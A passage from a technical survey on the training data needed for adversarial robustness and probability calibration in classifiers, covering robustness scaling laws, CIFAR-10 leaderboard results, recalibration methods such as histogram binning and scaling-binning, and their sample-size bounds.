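where the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. The third remains however large both become. Because it depends on FID, endless images from an imperfect generator lead to a different limit from endless perfect ones. The loss is the one used in TRADES, which mixes ordinary and robust performance, so the researchers had to convert it into robust accuracy. As a check, they left two of the generator settings out of the fit and compared the formula's predictions with those results.

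The best way to use more computation also depends on data quality. With the worst images, the best use of ten times the computation is to train a network about 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as many images. With images from one of the best generators, it is to train a network 3.6 times as large on 2.7 times as many images. The benefit of adding poor images shrinks sooner, so more of the extra computation is better used on a larger network.

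The law does not fully separate the effect of data from that of computation, because the networks generally used each image only once, so going from 5 million to 100 million images also meant twenty times as much training. Experiments by Rice and colleagues suggest that extra training alone did not cause the gain. A hundred passes through 50,000 real images also amount to 5 million training steps on single images, and beyond that point further training on the same images soon made robustness worse, whereas new images, even artificial ones, make longer training useful.

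Bartoldson and colleagues used the law to choose an efficient setup. Their network, trained on 300 million generated images, reached 74% robust accuracy. They also used the law to predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited perfect data and computation. Matching human performance, also about 90% by their estimate, would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. Their best network took a little over 10^21. The prediction extrapolates to almost a billion times more computation, so the exact ceiling is very uncertain, but measurements support the slow progress below it.

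They attribute the ceiling to some altered images no longer matching their labels. In a small study, people disagreed with the original label on roughly 10% of the altered images. For example, an altered image of a horse may look like another animal, and a classifier that names that animal still counts as wrong under the original-label definition. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that CIFAR-10 images of different classes lie much more than 2ρ apart, because an altered image can look like another class without coinciding with an existing image from that class.

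The best ordinary classifier of Uesato and colleagues reached 93% accuracy with at most 20,000 labelled images. If the ceiling is real, no training set would be large enough to raise robust accuracy at this radius above 90%, unless researchers change the definition of robust error or restrict the adversary to valid images.

### The leaderboard in 2026

Progress on the standard CIFAR-10 test has stalled. On 2 April 2026, the best entry on RobustBench was still the 2024 network of Bartoldson and colleagues, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% ordinary accuracy. On 3 April, the best CIFAR-100 entry was the 2023 network of Wang and colleagues, with 42.66% robust accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard for this radius, all published between 2018 and 2024.

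Robust accuracy rose from 47% in 2018 to 73.71% in 2024, although the dataset did not grow. Setting aside differences between the attacks, about 27 points of the failure that Schmidt and colleagues observed were therefore not due to the number of real images. A lack of data could still explain part of the remaining shortfall.

These figures are upper limits on the true robust accuracy. RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks, and any attack can miss alterations that would fool the network. The model of Carmon and colleagues had 62.5% robust accuracy against the strongest attack they tried in 2019, but only 59.53% on the leaderboard. Several later records have shrunk in the same way:

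- A 2024 method called MeanSparse modified the network of Bartoldson and colleagues and seemed to raise its robust accuracy to 75.28%. An attack adapted to the modification reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the original network.
- A 2021 defence built on an existing network had 71.28% against AutoAttack. Altered images made for the existing network fooled the new one often enough to lower this to 64.20%.

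A stronger attack can therefore lower an entire learning curve, so even a claim that n images are enough for a certain robust accuracy is provisional. Very small differences between entries also mean little, because an accuracy near 74% on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images has a standard error of about 0.4 points from chance alone.

Robust models usually also lose some ordinary accuracy, which robust accuracy alone does not measure. Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design and found an average loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at ρ = 8/255. For the largest design in the table of generated images, more data also reduced the loss, from about 10 points without generated images to about 2 points with the 50 million better images. Both losses are relative to the 95.34% accuracy of a related network.

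### Very large datasets without adversarial training

A different line of evidence concerns models that learned from enormous datasets without any special training for robustness. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They attacked them with random noise, geometric patterns laid over the image, inserted objects, blurring and similar damage, and changes of artistic style. They measured how often an attack changed a correct answer to a wrong one and fitted the line

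attack success (%) = 55.5 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images).

A tenfold increase in images is associated with a fall of about 3 percentage points. Across the full range of dataset sizes, an increase of about 18,000 times, the line falls only from 36% to 23%. A tenfold increase in parameters is associated with a fall of about 13 points. Larger models also tended to have larger datasets (a correlation of 0.59), so part of the small effect attributed to data may be due to model size. CLIP, a family of models trained on images paired with text, allows a cleaner comparison because it includes models of the same design trained on different numbers of images. Those trained on more images were almost always more robust.

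Individual models can lie far from the line. DINOv2-G, the most robust model, was trained on about 140 million carefully selected images. The line predicts an attack success rate of about 30% for a training set of that size, but the measured rate was 10.3%. Two other models were nearly as robust after training on roughly 155 times as many images, collected from the web.

These attacks can change an image by any amount and are not tailored to each model's weaknesses. The results are therefore weak evidence about the worst case within a small radius. In that worst case, the ordinarily trained network on RobustBench has 0% accuracy, compared with 94.78% on unmodified images.

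For text, Zimmerli and colleagues cite work that varies model size and computing power. In that work, larger language models are not consistently more robust. At a fixed model size, extra computation currently helps attackers more than defenders, although larger models gain more from defensive training. Because none of this work measures how robustness changes with the number of training examples, the ratios estimated for images cannot be applied to text classifiers.

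## Recalibrating a trained classifier with held-out examples

Calibration usually requires far fewer examples than robustness, because a user can calibrate a model that is already trained. Recalibration adjusts the model's predicted probabilities using held-out examples, which are labelled examples not used in training. Below, n is the number of held-out examples.

### One probability for every input

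The simplest calibrated model ignores its input and always outputs the frequency of label 1 among n examples. Its calibration error is the absolute difference between that frequency and the true one, and averages at most 1/(2√n). An average error of at most 0.02 therefore requires no more than 625 examples. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, calculate that about 150 examples keep the error within 0.1 with probability at least 90%.

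According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), the number of examples needed to reach calibration error ε is of order 1/ε², the same as for estimating a mean to within ε. No method can do better on every distribution, because when the inputs carry no information about the label, calibration amounts to estimating the bias of a coin.

This model cannot tell inputs apart, so accuracy has to come from somewhere else.

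### Keeping the classifier's answers

Recalibration can start from any trained classifier and keep its accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels 250 of 1,250 held-out scans abnormal, 200 of them correctly. It labels the other 1,000 normal, but 50 of those are abnormal. The recalibrated model gives a scan a 0.8 probability of being abnormal if the classifier labels it abnormal, and 0.05 if the classifier labels it normal. The labels don't change, so the classification error is still 8%.

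If the observed frequency for "abnormal" had been 0.4, the usual rule of answering 1 when the probability is at least 1/2 would have reversed those answers. The user can prevent this by keeping the original answer alongside the probability.

The number of examples follows from the size of the two groups. A group that makes up a share π of all inputs contains about πn held-out examples, so its observed frequency is off by at most about 1/(2√(πn)) on average. Its contribution to the calibration error is π times this, or √π/(2√n). Since √π + √(1 − π) is at most √2, the expected calibration error is at most about

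1/√(2n).

Reaching a calibration error of 0.02 takes about 1,250 examples in the worst case, where the groups are equally large and each label is equally likely to be 0 or 1. For the scans, whose frequencies are far from 1/2, the expected error with 1,250 examples is about 0.008. A classifier with classification error e needs at most about 2e/ε² held-out examples to reach a calibration error of ε, which is 400 for e = 8% and ε = 0.02. If e is below ε, it needs none, because a model that outputs only the probabilities 0 and 1 has a calibration error equal to its classification error.

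None of these numbers depends on the VC dimension d or the number of input coordinates, because the classifier is fixed before anyone looks at the held-out data. For linear classifiers on CIFAR-10 images, the agnostic rate of d/ε² for accuracy gives about 7.7 million examples when d = 3,073, ε = 0.02 and constants are set to one. Adding 1,250 held-out examples would increase that total by less than 0.02%.

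On some distributions, calibration can still require more examples than accuracy. If every input has label 1 with probability 0.7, a few dozen examples are usually enough to learn that always predicting 1 is most accurate, but estimating that probability to within 0.02 on average takes about 340.

The same step works for a robust classifier. It doesn't change the classifier's answer on any input, altered or not, so the robust error stays the same. But the calibration guarantee covers only inputs drawn from the same distribution as the held-out examples. A single calibrated confidence for all the answers of Bartoldson and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network would be about 94%, which is 20 points too high when every image is under attack. Recalibrating on attacked images would correct the confidence only for that attack and that share of attacked images.

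### More levels

With two levels, the model assigns the same probability to an obvious abnormality and a borderline one. Most classifiers compute a score that distinguishes them. Histogram binning, which Zadrozny and Elkan introduced in 2001, sorts the held-out examples by this score and divides them into B groups of equal size. It then assigns each group's range of scores a probability equal to the frequency of label 1 in that group.

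The previous calculation, with B groups and n held-out examples, gives an expected calibration error of at most about ½√(B/n). About B/(4ε²) examples are therefore enough to keep the error at or below ε. For 15 groups and an error of 0.02, that is about 9,400 examples.

This calculation assumes that the boundaries between groups are fixed in advance, whereas histogram binning sets them with the same examples it counts. Gupta and Ramdas prove that this double use does almost no harm. For example, if the only boundary is the median score of the held-out examples, then once its value is known, the examples below it behave like independent draws from the inputs with scores below that value. Their average label is therefore an unbiased estimate, and only the example on the boundary is lost. For a slightly randomized version, their bound on the expected error is √(B/(2n)), which doubles the number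 of examples for 15 levels to 18,750.

They also bound the error at every level at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, each stated probability is within

√( ln(2B/δ) / (2(⌊n/B⌋ − 1)) )

of the true frequency, where ⌊n/B⌋ is n/B rounded down. With ten levels and δ = 0.1, about 2,900 examples keep every level within 0.1. If the 90% only has to hold on average over inputs and held-out sets, 1,500 are enough. An earlier analysis, of a variant that sets the boundaries on one part of the data and counts labels on the other, required about 17,500 for this weaker guarantee. On a dataset of credit-card defaults, binning without the split achieved it with 500.

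### Calibration against sharpness

Fewer levels make calibration cheaper but the model less informative. Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, measure what a model loses by its sharpness, the variance of the true frequency of label 1 across the model's levels. The mean squared difference between label and stated probability splits into

variance of the label − sharpness + squared calibration error,

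where the last term is the average squared gap. In the scan example, the variance of the label is 0.16. A constant model has no sharpness, so its mean squared error is 0.16 even when its calibration is perfect. The two-level model has a sharpness of 0.09, which lowers the error to 0.07.

A simple case shows how to choose the number of levels. Suppose the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an input with score s has label 1 with probability s. A user who doesn't know this applies histogram binning with 1,000 held-out examples. The table gives the root-mean-square distance between the stated probability and s, and the two sources of that distance.

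| Levels | From merging different scores | From noisy frequencies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.144 | 0.019 | 0.146 |
| 10 | 0.029 | 0.041 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.129 | 0.129 |

Of the first two models, the two-level model is better calibrated, but its probabilities are three times as far from the truth as those of the ten-level model. The best number of levels here is the cube root of n, the number of examples, which gives a total distance from the truth of 1/(2n^(1/3)). Reducing that distance to 0.02 takes 15,625 examples and 25 levels, whereas a two-level model needs about 940 examples to reach a calibration error of 0.02.

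Sun and colleagues prove that the same rates hold in general. Up to logarithmic factors, the squared calibration error is at most of order B/n and the loss of sharpness is at most of order 1/B², so the best B is of order n^(1/3). Reaching a total distance of ε then takes on the order of 1/ε³ examples instead of 1/ε². They assume that the true probability never falls as the score rises and that it doesn't climb too steeply within a small share of the inputs.

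Recalibrating a model for a new population can take fewer labelled examples than the first recalibration did. Suppose a hospital recalibrated its model where half the scans were abnormal, and a clinic uses it where only 10% are. If abnormal scans look the same in both places, and so do normal scans, a formula converts the old probabilities into new ones, turning 0.8 into 0.31. The clinic only has to estimate how common abnormal scans are, which takes on the order of 1/ε² labelled examples. In a simulation with 1,000 old examples and 100 new ones, Sun and colleagues found a mean squared distance of 0.0034 with this method and 0.051 when they recalibrated from the 100 new examples alone.

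### Fitting a curve before binning

Scaling methods fit a function that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, so they don't need to count labels separately at each probability level. Platt scaling, for instance, fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. Estimating two parameters takes few examples, no matter how many distinct probabilities the curve produces.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) combine a fitted curve with binning in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*. Their scaling-binning method fits the curve on one part of the held-out data, uses a second part to divide the curve's values into B equally large groups, and uses a third to average the values in each group. Histogram binning would average the labels instead. If all the curve's values in a group lie between 0.70 and 0.71, their average is within 0.01 of the group's true average, while the average of 50 labels with a true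 frequency of 0.7 has a standard error of 0.065.

This reduces the number of examples from order B/ε² to order B + 1/ε², up to logarithms, where ε is now the root-mean-square gap. For B = 100 and ε = 0.02, with constants set to one, the number falls from 250,000 to 2,600. When Kumar and colleagues recalibrated a CIFAR-10 network with 1,000 examples and 100 levels per class, their method's calibration error was 35% lower than that of histogram binning.

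The saving in examples depends on the choice of curve. Under some smoothness conditions, the fitted curve's squared calibration error is at most twice that of the best curve in the chosen family, plus ε². If the best S-shaped curve has an error of 0.05, the guaranteed upper bound on the error stays above 0.07 no matter how much data the user adds, whereas histogram binning has no such limit.

### Probabilities that never repeat

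A scaling method without binning gives each score its own probability. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) prove in *Distribution-free binary classification* that no such method can guarantee calibration on every distribution, even with unlimited held-out data, which is a reason to bin the curve's output.

Suppose there are so many possible scores that a new input never shares its score with a held-out example. In the first case, each input's label is decided by its own fair coin toss. In the second, a single toss for each score decides the label of every input with that score. Held-out data look the same in both cases, but among inputs with a given score, the frequency of label 1 is 1/2 in the first case and either 0 or 1 in the second. A model that states a slightly different probability close to 1/2 for each score is therefore almost perfectly calibrated in the first case and off by about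 1/2 in the second. A model that states exactly 1/2 for every score is calibrated in both, because its calibration depends only on the overall frequency of label 1, which is about 1/2 in both cases.

Gupta and colleagues proved that if a method never maps two different scores to the same output, and its outputs are guaranteed to be within ε of the true frequency with probability 1 − δ on every distribution, then ε must be at least (1/2 − δ)/2. For δ = 0.1, that is 0.2. The result applies to Platt scaling and to temperature scaling, a popular method for neural networks that divides the network's raw outputs by one fitted number.

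The second world is extreme. When the true frequency changes smoothly with the score, a well-chosen curve can be calibrated in practice, but the user has to assume that smoothness. Merging scores into a fixed number of levels avoids this assumption.

### Measuring the calibration error

The calibration error of a model with continuous outputs also cannot be measured from a test set, because it is almost zero in one of the two worlds and about 1/2 in the other, and no test set can distinguish them. The usual binned estimate averages over each bin, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Kumar and colleagues prove that for any choice of bins there is a distribution on which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. Binning also underestimated the error of a network recalibrated on ImageNet by Platt scaling. The estimate was about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that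 the error was at least twice as large.

Finer bins have the opposite problem. Each holds fewer test examples, so more of the measured miscalibration is due to chance. For a perfectly calibrated model with 100 levels, all near 1/2, the standard estimate of squared error from 1,000 test examples is about 0.025, which corresponds to a typical gap of 0.16. Meteorologists devised a correction that subtracts the expected contribution of chance. Kumar and colleagues consider estimating a root-mean-square error of size ε to within a constant factor, for a model with a finite number B of levels. They show that the correction lowers the number of test examples needed from order B/ε² to order √B/ε², up to logarithms. With 100 levels, that is a tenth as many.

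Another option is to measure calibration differently. The expected calibration error is the maximum of E[ s(f(X)) · (Y − f(X)) ] over functions s that may jump between +1 and −1. The smooth calibration error allows only functions s between −1 and +1 that change by at most as much as the stated probability does. Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, cite a proof that a test set of n examples is enough to estimate the smooth calibration error to within order 1/√n, even for continuous outputs. In the earlier two-point example, a tiny change in the stated probabilities raised the expected calibration error to 0.49, but it raises the smooth calibration error only to 0.005. A low smooth calibration error guarantees less, however, because a model can achieve it even when each exact probability it states is far from the actual frequency of the outcome.

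### Many classes

A classifier with k classes outputs a list of k probabilities, and the number of held-out examples needed to recalibrate it depends on how much of that list must be calibrated.

Calibrating only the model's confidence in its top answer takes the fewest examples. This is a two-class problem, with label 1 if the answer is right, so the number of original classes doesn't matter. Kumar and colleagues give a medical example in which this isn't enough. If a system gives a 50% chance of a benign tumour and a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer, the doctor needs the 10% to be right too.

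Calibrating each of k classes separately means solving k two-class problems with the same held-out examples. Extending the guarantee of Gupta and Ramdas to all of them replaces ln(2B/δ) with ln(2Bk/δ). With ten levels and a tolerance of 0.1, a thousand classes need about 6,100 examples, compared with 2,700 for one. However, a tolerance of 0.1 is useless for a class that occurs once in a thousand inputs. The separately adjusted probabilities may also no longer add up to 1.

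The strictest requirement, canonical calibration, is that among all inputs given the same list of probabilities, each class occurs as often as its listed probability. Counting labels for each list quickly becomes impractical as the number of classes grows. If the probabilities are multiples of 0.1, there are 66 possible lists for three classes and 92,378 for ten. Setting B to 92,378 in the two-class formula B/(4ε²) gives about 58 million examples for an error of 0.02.

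If only the model's answers need to be preserved, the two-level method still works. The user replaces each of the k answers with the observed frequencies of all k classes among the held-out inputs that received it. The same calculation as before gives an expected error, summed over the classes, of at most about √(k(k − 1)/n). Reducing this bound to 0.02 for ten classes takes 225,000 examples, and the number required grows only quadratically with k. But the new model can output only k different lists of probabilities, so it loses any information in how the original model's probabilities varied among inputs with the same answer.

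Bairaktari and Nguyen (2025), in *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓ_p Error*, want to keep that information, hence their requirement that accuracy, which they measure by squared error, stay close to the original model's. They group similar lists into bins and multiply the gap for each bin and class by the bin's probability. Their calibration error is the ℓ_p norm of these products. For p = 1 it is the sum, which corresponds to the expected calibration error, and for p = ∞ it is the largest single product. For every p above 1, they prove that a polynomial number of examples is enough, of order

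( 2^(1/(p−1)) / ε^(p/(p−1)) )²

up to logarithmic factors, and the number of classes enters only through a logarithm. The table sets the constants to one and leaves the logarithms out.

| p | Order of examples | For ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 1/ε² | 100 |
| 2 | 4/ε⁴ | 40,000 |
| 1.5 | 16/ε⁶ | 16 million |
| 1.1 | 2²⁰/ε²² | about 10²⁸ |

For p = ∞, a bin with probability below ε cannot contribute more than ε, so only about 1/ε bins matter, no matter how many lists are possible. As p approaches 1, rare bins contribute more and the bound grows without limit.

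The rows measure calibration error differently, so the same ε does not mean equally good calibration. Suppose a model spreads its inputs evenly over 1,000 lists of class probabilities and misstates the probability of one class by 0.5 in each list. Counting that class alone, its error is 0.5 for p = 1, 0.016 for p = 2 and 0.0005 for p = ∞. A model could therefore meet the guarantee that needs the fewest examples even if every probability it states for that class is badly wrong.

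For p = 1, Bairaktari and Nguyen describe the number of examples needed as exponential in the number of classes. They cite *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum, 2024), which shows that even testing whether a model is perfectly calibrated can take exponentially many examples under a natural measure of distance from calibration. Gopalan and colleagues propose projected smooth calibration as a replacement. It checks weighted sums of the stated probabilities, such as the total for all dog breeds. As with smooth calibration error for two classes, the weight the check gives to a prediction can change only gradually as the prediction changes. Models can be checked this way efficiently even when there are many classes.

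## Calibration that comes with training itself

Recalibration takes little extra work, but it is unnecessary if training already produces a calibrated model. Often it doesn't. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) cites a network that Guo and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100 in 2017. Its average confidence was 87%, but it labelled only 72% of test images correctly. Bai and colleagues show that a much smaller model, trained on plenty of data, is overconfident too, so the common explanation that overconfident networks are large enough to memorize their training data is incomplete.

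### Logistic regression

Logistic regression gives each input a score s = ⟨w, x⟩ and assigns label 1 the probability g(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Bai and colleagues study it under favourable conditions. The inputs have p independent standard normal coordinates, the labels follow a logistic model with some true weights w\*, and the number of training examples n is much larger than p. They prove that the fitted model is still overconfident at every predicted probability above 1/2, by an amount proportional to p/n. The proof assumes that n and p grow together at a fixed ratio.

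The fitted weights ŵ are a slightly stretched copy of w\* plus noise in the other p − 1 directions. If w\* has length 1 and n = 100p, the stretch is about 1% and the noise has length 0.22, so ŵ points about 12° away from w\*. When an input gets a high score, part of that score comes from the noise and carries no information about the label. If θ is the angle between ŵ and w\*, the true frequency of label 1 among inputs with score s is

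E[ g( s·‖w\*‖cos θ/‖ŵ‖ + ‖w\*‖ sin θ·Z ) ],

where Z is a standard normal variable. In this example the factor multiplying s is about 0.94, and a stated probability of 80% corresponds to a true frequency of about 78.5%.

The excess classification error depends only on θ. The fitted model and the best classifier disagree on the inputs between their two boundaries, and the share of such inputs is proportional to θ. Each disagreement adds little error, an amount also proportional to θ, because labels near the true boundary are almost equally likely to be either class. The excess error is therefore proportional to θ², which is of order p/n.

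For ‖w\*‖ = 1, the excess classification error is about 0.48·p/n and the calibration error is about 0.96·p/n. At n = 100p, the model's classification error is about half a percentage point above the lowest achievable error of 32.5%, and its calibration error is about one point. Both errors shrink at the same rate, but calibration error takes about twice as many examples to reach the same level as excess classification error.

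This changes if p stays fixed while n grows. Bai and colleagues note that the gap at any stated probability then fluctuates around zero by an amount of order 1/√n. This comes from the length of ŵ, which the learner has to estimate from the data. An error in the length changes every stated probability but none of the predicted labels, so it harms calibration without affecting accuracy. The table gives approximate errors in percentage points for p = 100 and ‖w\*‖ = 1.

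| Training examples | Excess classification error | Calibration error from overconfidence | Calibration error from the random length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.048 | 0.096 | 0.091 |
| 1 million | 0.0048 | 0.0096 | 0.029 |
| 10 million | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.009 |

Reducing the excess classification error to 0.01 points takes about 480,000 examples, and reducing the calibration error to the same level takes about 8 million. In general, reaching an error of ε here takes order p/ε examples for accuracy and order p/ε + 1/ε² for calibration. The extra 1/ε² is the order of examples it usually takes to estimate a single number to within ε, and it matters only when ε is smaller than about 1/p.

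Whether the error is overconfidence or underconfidence depends on the shape of the curve g. Bai and colleagues prove that any symmetric curve that bends downwards for all positive scores leads to overconfidence at every stated probability above 1/2. They also construct a curve that bends upwards just above zero and leads to underconfidence, but in simulations the underconfidence appeared only at stated probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51.

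Overconfidence also appeared outside the Gaussian model, in logistic regression trained on the 25,000 images in the first five classes of CIFAR-10. The model was overconfident with the real labels, and more so with artificial labels drawn from a fitted logistic model. Penalizing large weights generally reduces the calibration error, although the best penalty for calibration may not be the best one for accuracy.

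### The gap between training and test data

When there are fewer examples than coordinates, a linear classifier can often separate the training classes perfectly. Logistic regression then has no finite solution. The weights keep growing during training, and the predicted probabilities move towards 0 and 1 whether or not the labels are that predictable. Large neural networks behave similarly when they fit every training label.

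Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, study such networks by splitting the calibration error on test data into two parts:

test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|.

The inequality always holds. It is useful because of two experimental findings about networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The training ECE was close to zero, even for networks that still misclassified many training images. The second term, the calibration gap, was no larger than the ordinary generalization gap, |test error − training error|.

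In their main experiments, they trained networks to tell cars from trucks using CIFAR-5m, a set of 5 million artificial training images from a generator trained on CIFAR-10. One group of networks trained on the same 10,000 images 100 times. Another trained on a million images once each, which is the same amount of training but with little opportunity to memorize. The networks included convolutional networks, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, and none used data augmentation.

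A vision transformer trained on the repeated images was well calibrated early on, with training and test calibration errors both below 5% while its test error was still above 20%. After about a thousand updates it had become overconfident, making most of its predictions with at least 90% confidence. Its test error kept falling, but its test calibration error rose until it was close to the test error. When the model was trained on fresh images, its calibration error stayed low throughout.

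Carrell and colleagues also varied the number of repeated images from 500 to 10,000. Final test error and test calibration error fell together, roughly along a straight line. The same pattern held with all ten classes and 25,000 images.

If both findings hold for a network, its calibration error on new data is at most the difference between its test error and its training error. A training set large enough to bring those errors within ε of each other therefore also keeps calibration error to about ε, with no extra examples. Neither finding is a theorem, however. The earlier two-point model, which outputs 0.49 and 0.51, has no classification error but a calibration error of 0.49 on both training and new data. Cross-entropy training tends not to produce such models because higher confidence in correct answers lowers the loss.

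### A network that fits noisy labels

Suppose there are two classes, and 10% of labels are flipped at random in both the training data and new data. No classifier can then have an error below 10% on new data. The table compares two networks that reach this limit.

| | Fits every training label | Ignores the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 0 | 10% |
| Test error | 10% | 10% |
| Stated confidence | 100% | 90% |
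| Training calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Test calibration error | 10% | 0 |

Carrell and colleagues point out that if a network fits every label and cross-entropy training continues indefinitely, its test calibration error converges to its test error. The first network in the table therefore remains miscalibrated by 10% even though its accuracy cannot improve. More examples don't help if the network can fit them all and trains for long enough. As examples are added, a network of fixed size eventually can't memorize all the flipped labels, so its training error rises towards 10% and the gap closes.

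Without label noise, the calibration error still converges to the test error, but more data can now bring the test error close to zero. A network that fits all its training labels therefore becomes calibrated as it becomes accurate, but only when the input determines the label.

Limiting how much any one example can influence the model also helps calibration carry over from training data to new data. Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Get*, call training stable if changing one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a small amount. They prove that calibration carries over when training is stable, and that the average of any property measured between 0 and 1 differs by at most that same amount between training and new data.

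Differentially private training, which clips each example's influence and adds noise to the updates, is stable in this sense. But the guarantee is weak unless privacy is strict. In the simplest form of differential privacy, a privacy parameter of 0.1 limits the difference to 5 percentage points, while a parameter of 1 allows 46. Private training can also reduce accuracy, and Kulynych and colleagues cite a study of face images in which accuracy fell more for darker-skinned people. Adding noise without a formal privacy guarantee reduced the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues had found in adversarial training.

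### When minimizing the loss is enough

Squared loss and cross-entropy are proper losses, which means that predicting the true probability minimizes the expected loss. A miscalibrated model therefore always has a higher expected loss on new data than it would after perfect recalibration. For squared loss, the difference is the squared calibration error in Sun and colleagues' decomposition.

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2019) used this to show, as Bai and colleagues summarize the result, that any classifier's calibration error is at most the square root of its excess logistic loss over the best possible predictor. For squared loss, the argument is short. The excess loss is the mean squared distance between the stated and the true probability, so its square root is at least the mean distance. The calibration error cannot exceed the mean distance, because averaging over inputs with the same stated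 probability can cancel differences but not increase them.

The bound can be loose because it does not account for this cancellation. For logistic regression, it is of order √(p/n). At n = 100p, this gives 10% if the constant is one, whereas the actual calibration error is about 1%. The bound also guarantees good calibration only for a model that is close to the best predictor of any kind.

Błasiok and colleagues (2023) found a weaker condition, which Futami and Nitanda describe. Their post-processing gap is the largest reduction in expected squared loss that anyone could achieve by adding a correction h(f(x)) to the stated probability f(x). The correction may depend only on f(x) and must change gradually with it. They prove that

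(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × (smooth calibration error).

If no such correction would lower the loss by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. A model can meet this condition without being close to the best predictor. For example, a model that always outputs the overall frequency of label 1 has no post-processing gap, because no such correction lowers its loss.

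The network that fits noisy labels has a squared loss of 0.1 on new data, and changing its predicted probabilities from 1 and 0 to 0.9 and 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.09. The gap is therefore 0.01, and the smooth calibration error is 0.05 if the classes are equally common. This network has minimized its training loss, but the theorem concerns the loss on new data. *V-ECE* uses a similar relation to measure calibration, by fitting a correction and estimating how much the correction lowers the loss.

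Futami and Nitanda supply the missing step from training data to new data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in a class satisfies

smCE(new data) ≤ smCE(training data) + C₁·R·(log 2n)² + C₂/√n + √(2 ln(3/δ)/n),

where smCE is the smooth calibration error, C₁ and C₂ are constants, and R is the Rademacher complexity of the class, its ability to fit random signs. A direct proof would have to count every combination of a model with a test function s, which is a much richer class. Their bound depends only on the models themselves, at the price of the logarithmic factor.

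When R is of order √(d/n), the bound guarantees that the smooth calibration error on new data is within ε of its training value once the sample has order d/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors. This matches the agnostic rate for accuracy, so a sample large enough for accuracy in the worst case is, up to those factors, also large enough for calibration in this weaker sense. The bound does not guarantee a small gap for networks that can fit any labels, because their R does not shrink as n grows. No valid bound could guarantee one for all such networks, since the noisy-label network has a smooth calibration error of 0 on the training data and 0.05 on new data for every n.

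Training also has to make the first term small. The derivative of the squared loss with respect to the stated probability is proportional to f(x) − y, the same difference that calibration error averages. So a learner that corrects its outputs until no available correction lowers the training loss also removes miscalibration on the training set, which may explain why Carrell and colleagues found so little of it there. Futami and Nitanda analyse gradient-boosted trees, kernel boosting and two-layer networks in this way. For kernel boosting and two-layer networks, under a margin assumption, they derive how many examples and training steps are enough to bring both the classification error and the smooth calibration error down to ε.

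*$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) proves that penalizing large weights during training can also guarantee a small smooth calibration error. In its simulations with one-dimensional inputs, the error fell as n grew, and a moderate penalty worked better than a weak or strong one.

### Measurements at different training-set sizes

Mohammadzadeh, Prachaseree and Lejeune (2022), in *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics*, trained models on 200 to 10,000 examples to predict whether a simulated column would buckle. On each of three datasets, more training data lowered both classification error and calibration error for Gaussian processes, support vector machines and ensembles of ten networks. For the ensembles, the correlations between the two errors on the three datasets were 0.98, 0.73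 and 0.98. Across all models and datasets, the correlation was only 0.52, so low classification error did not reliably indicate good calibration across different kinds of model.

These labels come from a simulation and are determined by the input, so they contain little or no noise. In that case, calibration should improve with accuracy. Averaging ten networks improved calibration on all seven datasets in the study, whereas temperature scaling with 1,000 held-out examples gave inconsistent results. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues suggest that extra labelled examples may be more useful for training than for recalibration.

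*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) found no such trend when it fine-tuned a model on less tidy data, labelled by a language model. Calibration error was highest (9.6%) with 10% of the data and lowest (4.1%) with 20%. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.8 points with 5% of the data and by 6.6 points with all of it. The calibration error of a simpler classifier based on short sequences of text rose from 12.3% to 15.9% with more data.

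This is weak evidence that more data harms calibration, because calibration varied about as much between repeated runs as between dataset sizes. The procedure also used held-back examples, only 14 of them at the smallest size, to readjust the main model's confidence, so the results do not isolate the effect of training.

### Accuracy and calibration across image models

According to Carrell and colleagues, a 2005 study found neural networks reasonably calibrated, Guo and colleagues found the networks of 2017 poorly calibrated, and Minderer and colleagues found those of 2021 calibrated again. Guo and colleagues also observed that deeper and wider networks were more accurate but more overconfident.

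*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 image models on ImageNet and found the opposite pattern, with lower calibration error in more accurate models. One part of the paper reports this link as statistically significant, but another leaves accuracy out of the list of properties significantly related to calibration. The link is not significant within convolutional networks or within transformers, and the estimated correlation is positive for convolutional networks and negative for transformers. The overall pattern may therefore partly reflect the mix of model types in the collection.

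Comparing similar models trained on different datasets is more informative about the effect of training data. Hesse and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet-1k with counterparts trained on the larger ImageNet-21k.

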